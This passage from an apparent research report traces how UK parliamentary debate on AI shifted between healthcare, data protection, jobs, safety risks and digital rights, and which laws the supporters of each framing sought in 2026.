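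She then added 501 speeches from 40 sessions held between December 2022 and April 2024. Healthcare and data protection were still prominent, and a new group about the risks of AI had appeared. This supports accumulation, but the new group may partly reflect how she chose the speeches. The first sample included passing mentions in any debate, while the second came only from debates with AI in the title, whose speakers are more likely to dwell on risk. The new group also covers risks in general, so it does not show how many speakers had catastrophe in mind.

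Jobs also remained part of the discussion. Across the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, the share of speeches on AI that mentioned its effects on work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in the first four months of 2026. They give no separate trend for Britain, but the Commons workforce inquiry, the human rights inquiry and the safety inquiry all took evidence in 2026.

Within a single report, space given to one framing left less for the others. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave 14 pages of *Guardrails for growth* to the ten gaps in AI safety and two to digital rights, while the human rights committee did roughly the reverse in its report.

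Supporters of different framings also asked for different laws. In June 2026 Lord Holmes, a Conservative, pressed ministers on the case for a bill covering AI in every sector (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In July the government told peers it was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief), and in September Sobel introduced his proposed ban.
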